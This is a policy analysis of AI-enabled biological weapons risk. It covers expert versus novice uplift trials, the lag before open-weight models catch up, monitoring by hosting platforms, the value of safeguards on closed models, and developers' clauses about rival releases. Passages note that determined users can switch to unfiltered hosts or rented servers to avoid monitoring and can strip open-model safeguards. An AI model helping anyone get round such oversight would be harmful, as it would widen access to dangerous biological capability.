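Some critics of the Active Site trial think it should have studied trained biologists instead of novices. Trained biologists know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so they should benefit from a new model before novices do. If regulators wait for novices to succeed, they may act long after the model became useful to experts. The historical cases also involve trained people. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in science, and a senior American biodefence researcher probably carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001.

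The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would attempt mass murder given the means. That is 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among the 200,000 with biology doctorates. The number of extra successes is the number of attempts multiplied by the rise in the success rate. If a model raised the experts' success rate from 10% to 25%, it would add 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03 expected successes. Raising the success rate of the 300 novices by just 0.01 percentage points would add the same number.

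No trial with a few hundred participants could detect a rise that small, so a null result among novices is less reassuring than it sounds. The calculation assumes that experts are no more likely than anyone else to want to do harm, and that their attacks would be no more damaging. If a successful expert attack did 100 times as much damage, the novices' success rate would have to rise by one percentage point to matter as much.

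Choosing between novices and experts also leaves out a large middle group, such as people with a biology degree and some laboratory experience who get stuck at particular steps. The Active Site trial did not include them. Trials with more experienced people are harder to design because participants' skills vary so much. One solution is to give each person two matched tasks, one with AI and one without, and compare the results.

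OpenAI's thresholds put novices and experts in the opposite order to the critics. "High" concerns novices and known threats, and a model can reach the next level, "Critical", by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. This contradicts the critics less than it seems to, because the experts' task is much harder. OpenAI also defines a novice as anyone with a basic technical background, which would exclude many of the novices in Zhang and colleagues' trial. But a model that only helped experts make known threats faster would meet neither definition.

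The date an open model catches up matters less for some experts than for novices, because a researcher at an approved institution may already have a trusted-access version of the closed model. For everyone else, the open release may be the first chance to use that level of ability without safeguards.

### Hardware and hosts

The most capable open models are too large for an ordinary computer. Beam, for example, needs about 500 gigabytes of memory even at one byte per parameter. That takes seven 80-gigabyte chips, which few individuals own.

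Renting is much cheaper. Kapoor and colleagues cite a price of $1.80 an hour for an 80-gigabyte chip in February 2024. At that rate, an eight-chip machine would cost about $14 an hour, or $350 a day. This might put off a casual user, but it wouldn't stop anyone who could afford the laboratory work. Smaller models are cheaper still to run, and OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b to run on one such chip.

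The possibility of monitoring is a better reason to expect less risk. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish three places where someone might run an open model, and the chance of detection differs between them:

- On the user's own hardware, nobody else sees the questions.
- On a general-purpose cloud service, the provider rents out the machine and may not know which model is running on it.
- On a dedicated hosting platform, the host knows which model it is serving, so it could work with the developer to filter requests or watch for misuse.

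Dedicated hosting platforms are the most convenient option, so safeguards there would probably reach most casual users. A determined user could switch to a host with no filters or rent a machine to run the model. Monitoring by hosts would therefore restore some of a closed product's protection, but mostly against the people who pose the least danger. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* examines mistakes by distributors as well as by developers and governments.

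The cost of hardware delays when someone can run a given capability at home, unobserved, because smaller models take longer to reach the same level. But someone willing to rent a server can run it as soon as an open model with that capability is released.

### Whether companies will keep publishing weights

A projection assumes that someone will keep publishing strong models. Companies choose to do this and could stop if it became unprofitable or too dangerous, or if a government forbade it. The first recommendation in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) is that developers and governments recognise that some models will be too dangerous to open "at least initially", and its examples include models that could materially help with biological weapons. If everyone followed that advice, open models' lag in dangerous biology could last for years.

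But nearly every leading developer would have to follow it. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Mistral, Amazon and Reflection AI all published weights in 2026. If each had an 80% chance of stopping before its models reached some dangerous level, and they decided independently, the chance of all six stopping would be only 26%. A government could stop several companies at once, so assuming independence is too pessimistic. But these six are based in China, France and the United States, so no single government could stop them all.

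Stopping would also do nothing about weights that people had already downloaded, so a ban has to come before an open model reaches the dangerous level. Developers could achieve something similar without a ban by filtering dangerous biology out of the training data, provided further training didn't undo the effect.

These possibilities are a reason to extend the late end of a projected window, but they don't justify dropping the projection, especially since the lag could also shrink, as it did in AISI's estimates for cybersecurity.

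### What safeguards on closed models are worth

SecureBio argues that even the best safeguards on closed models provide little practical security if capable, permissive open models are freely available, because anyone who is refused can use one of those instead. If open models do catch up within months, then by this argument there may be little point in Anthropic or OpenAI blocking virology questions.

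On the other view, safeguards keep each new generation of capabilities out of general reach until open models match it. The 2023 recommendation to withhold dangerous models "at least initially" rests on similar reasoning. A model too dangerous to release openly today may be less dangerous once society has better defences.

In a hypothetical timeline that illustrates the disagreement, closed models reach a new level of biological ability every six months, and open models match each level four months later.

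| Month | Best closed model | Best open model | What closed safeguards keep back |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Reaches level 1 | Below level 1 | Level 1 |
| May | Level 1 | Reaches level 1 | Nothing |
| July | Reaches level 2 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
| November | Level 2 | Reaches level 2 | Nothing |
| The next January | Reaches level 3 | Level 2 | Level 3 |

SecureBio's view is clearly right about May and June, when an open model offers everything the closed one does. It is also right about the following months if level 1 is enough for a catastrophe, because an attacker wouldn't need level 2. The other view assumes that each new level enables some serious harm that the last one didn't, and that the safeguards work. If closed models reached a new level every four months or less, the safeguards would always be blocking some capability that open models didn't yet offer.

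#### How much a delay is worth

Suppose that freely available frontier models would cause one unit of harm a month in the first year and three units a month in the second. Without safeguards, the total after two years is 12 + 36 = 48 units. With perfect safeguards and a four-month open-weight lag, the harm starts four months later. The two-year total is then 36 units, from four months with no harm, twelve months at one unit a month and eight months at three.

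The safeguards have prevented 12 units of harm, which is four months of harm at the *latest* rate. In general, the harm avoided by any given date equals what the unguarded frontier would have caused over the most recent lag. A delay of a few months therefore prevents little harm while models are fairly harmless and a great deal once they are dangerous. Imperfect safeguards prevent less. If people who got past them still caused a fifth of the harm, the safeguards would prevent 9.6 units instead of 12.

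So far the calculation assumes that nobody uses the extra time. If defenders used each four-month delay to halve the harm that a given level could do, the two-year total would fall from 36 units to 18. The benefit would also last after open models caught up.

This view is weakest in assuming that defenders can do much in four months. A DNA supplier might be able to update its screening in that time, but new vaccines and better disease surveillance usually take years. However, defenders can carry work over from one model to the next. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) proposes a repeating cycle of adaptation as a complement to controls on the models themselves. Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues report in *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* on a RAND workshop that produced preliminary plans for a range of defences, with responsibilities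 for each. Defenders who begin such work when the trend is clear have much longer than the four-month lag.

The delay also varies with the kind of knowledge. SecureBio's argument uses a general lag, but in the GPT-5.5 back-test open models were much slower to catch up on rare, specialised knowledge than on routine laboratory methods. If that difference is real, safeguards on closed models delay access to specialised knowledge the longest, and this is probably also the knowledge most worth protecting.

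Safeguards also block legitimate research. Once an open model can answer the filtered questions equally well, the filter protects the public less but hinders scientists as much as before, which gives the company a reason to relax it.

### What developers' frameworks say about rivals

The leading companies have written policies on how they handle dangerous capabilities, and some of these cover what happens when a rival is less careful. OpenAI's clause applies when another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may lower its own requirements in that area, provided that it:

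- judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- acknowledges the change publicly
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI published it. OpenAI says the last condition is meant to avoid a race to the bottom. The condition sets a meaningful minimum when the comparison is with another closed product, but almost none when it is with an open-weight model, because nearly any filter is more protective than safeguards that users can remove.

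OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI doesn't attach the three conditions to that review, so a rival's release could influence a decision without any public acknowledgement.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to severe risks. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the framework would change, so the clause may change too.

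Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the October 2024 version of its policy that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's addition to the risk would then be small. It would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate. This is the marginal-risk argument applied to a closed model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has an appendix on commitments related to competitors and a separate section on the measures Anthropic recommends to the whole industry.

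Anthropic's rewrite of the policy in February 2026 caused a dispute about conditional promises. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that the earlier policy had read as unconditional, and that making it depend on other companies was a massive change. GovAI, an AI policy research group, is more sympathetic in its analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow, but it worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

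Google DeepMind took a similar position in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which it has since revised. It wrote that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless the whole field adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on what others did.

OpenAI could not use its clause on the basis of a projected date alone, because the clause requires confirmation that a release has already happened. For an open-weight model, convincing confirmation would require testing the altered model as well as the released one, and OpenAI would probably have to do that testing itself.
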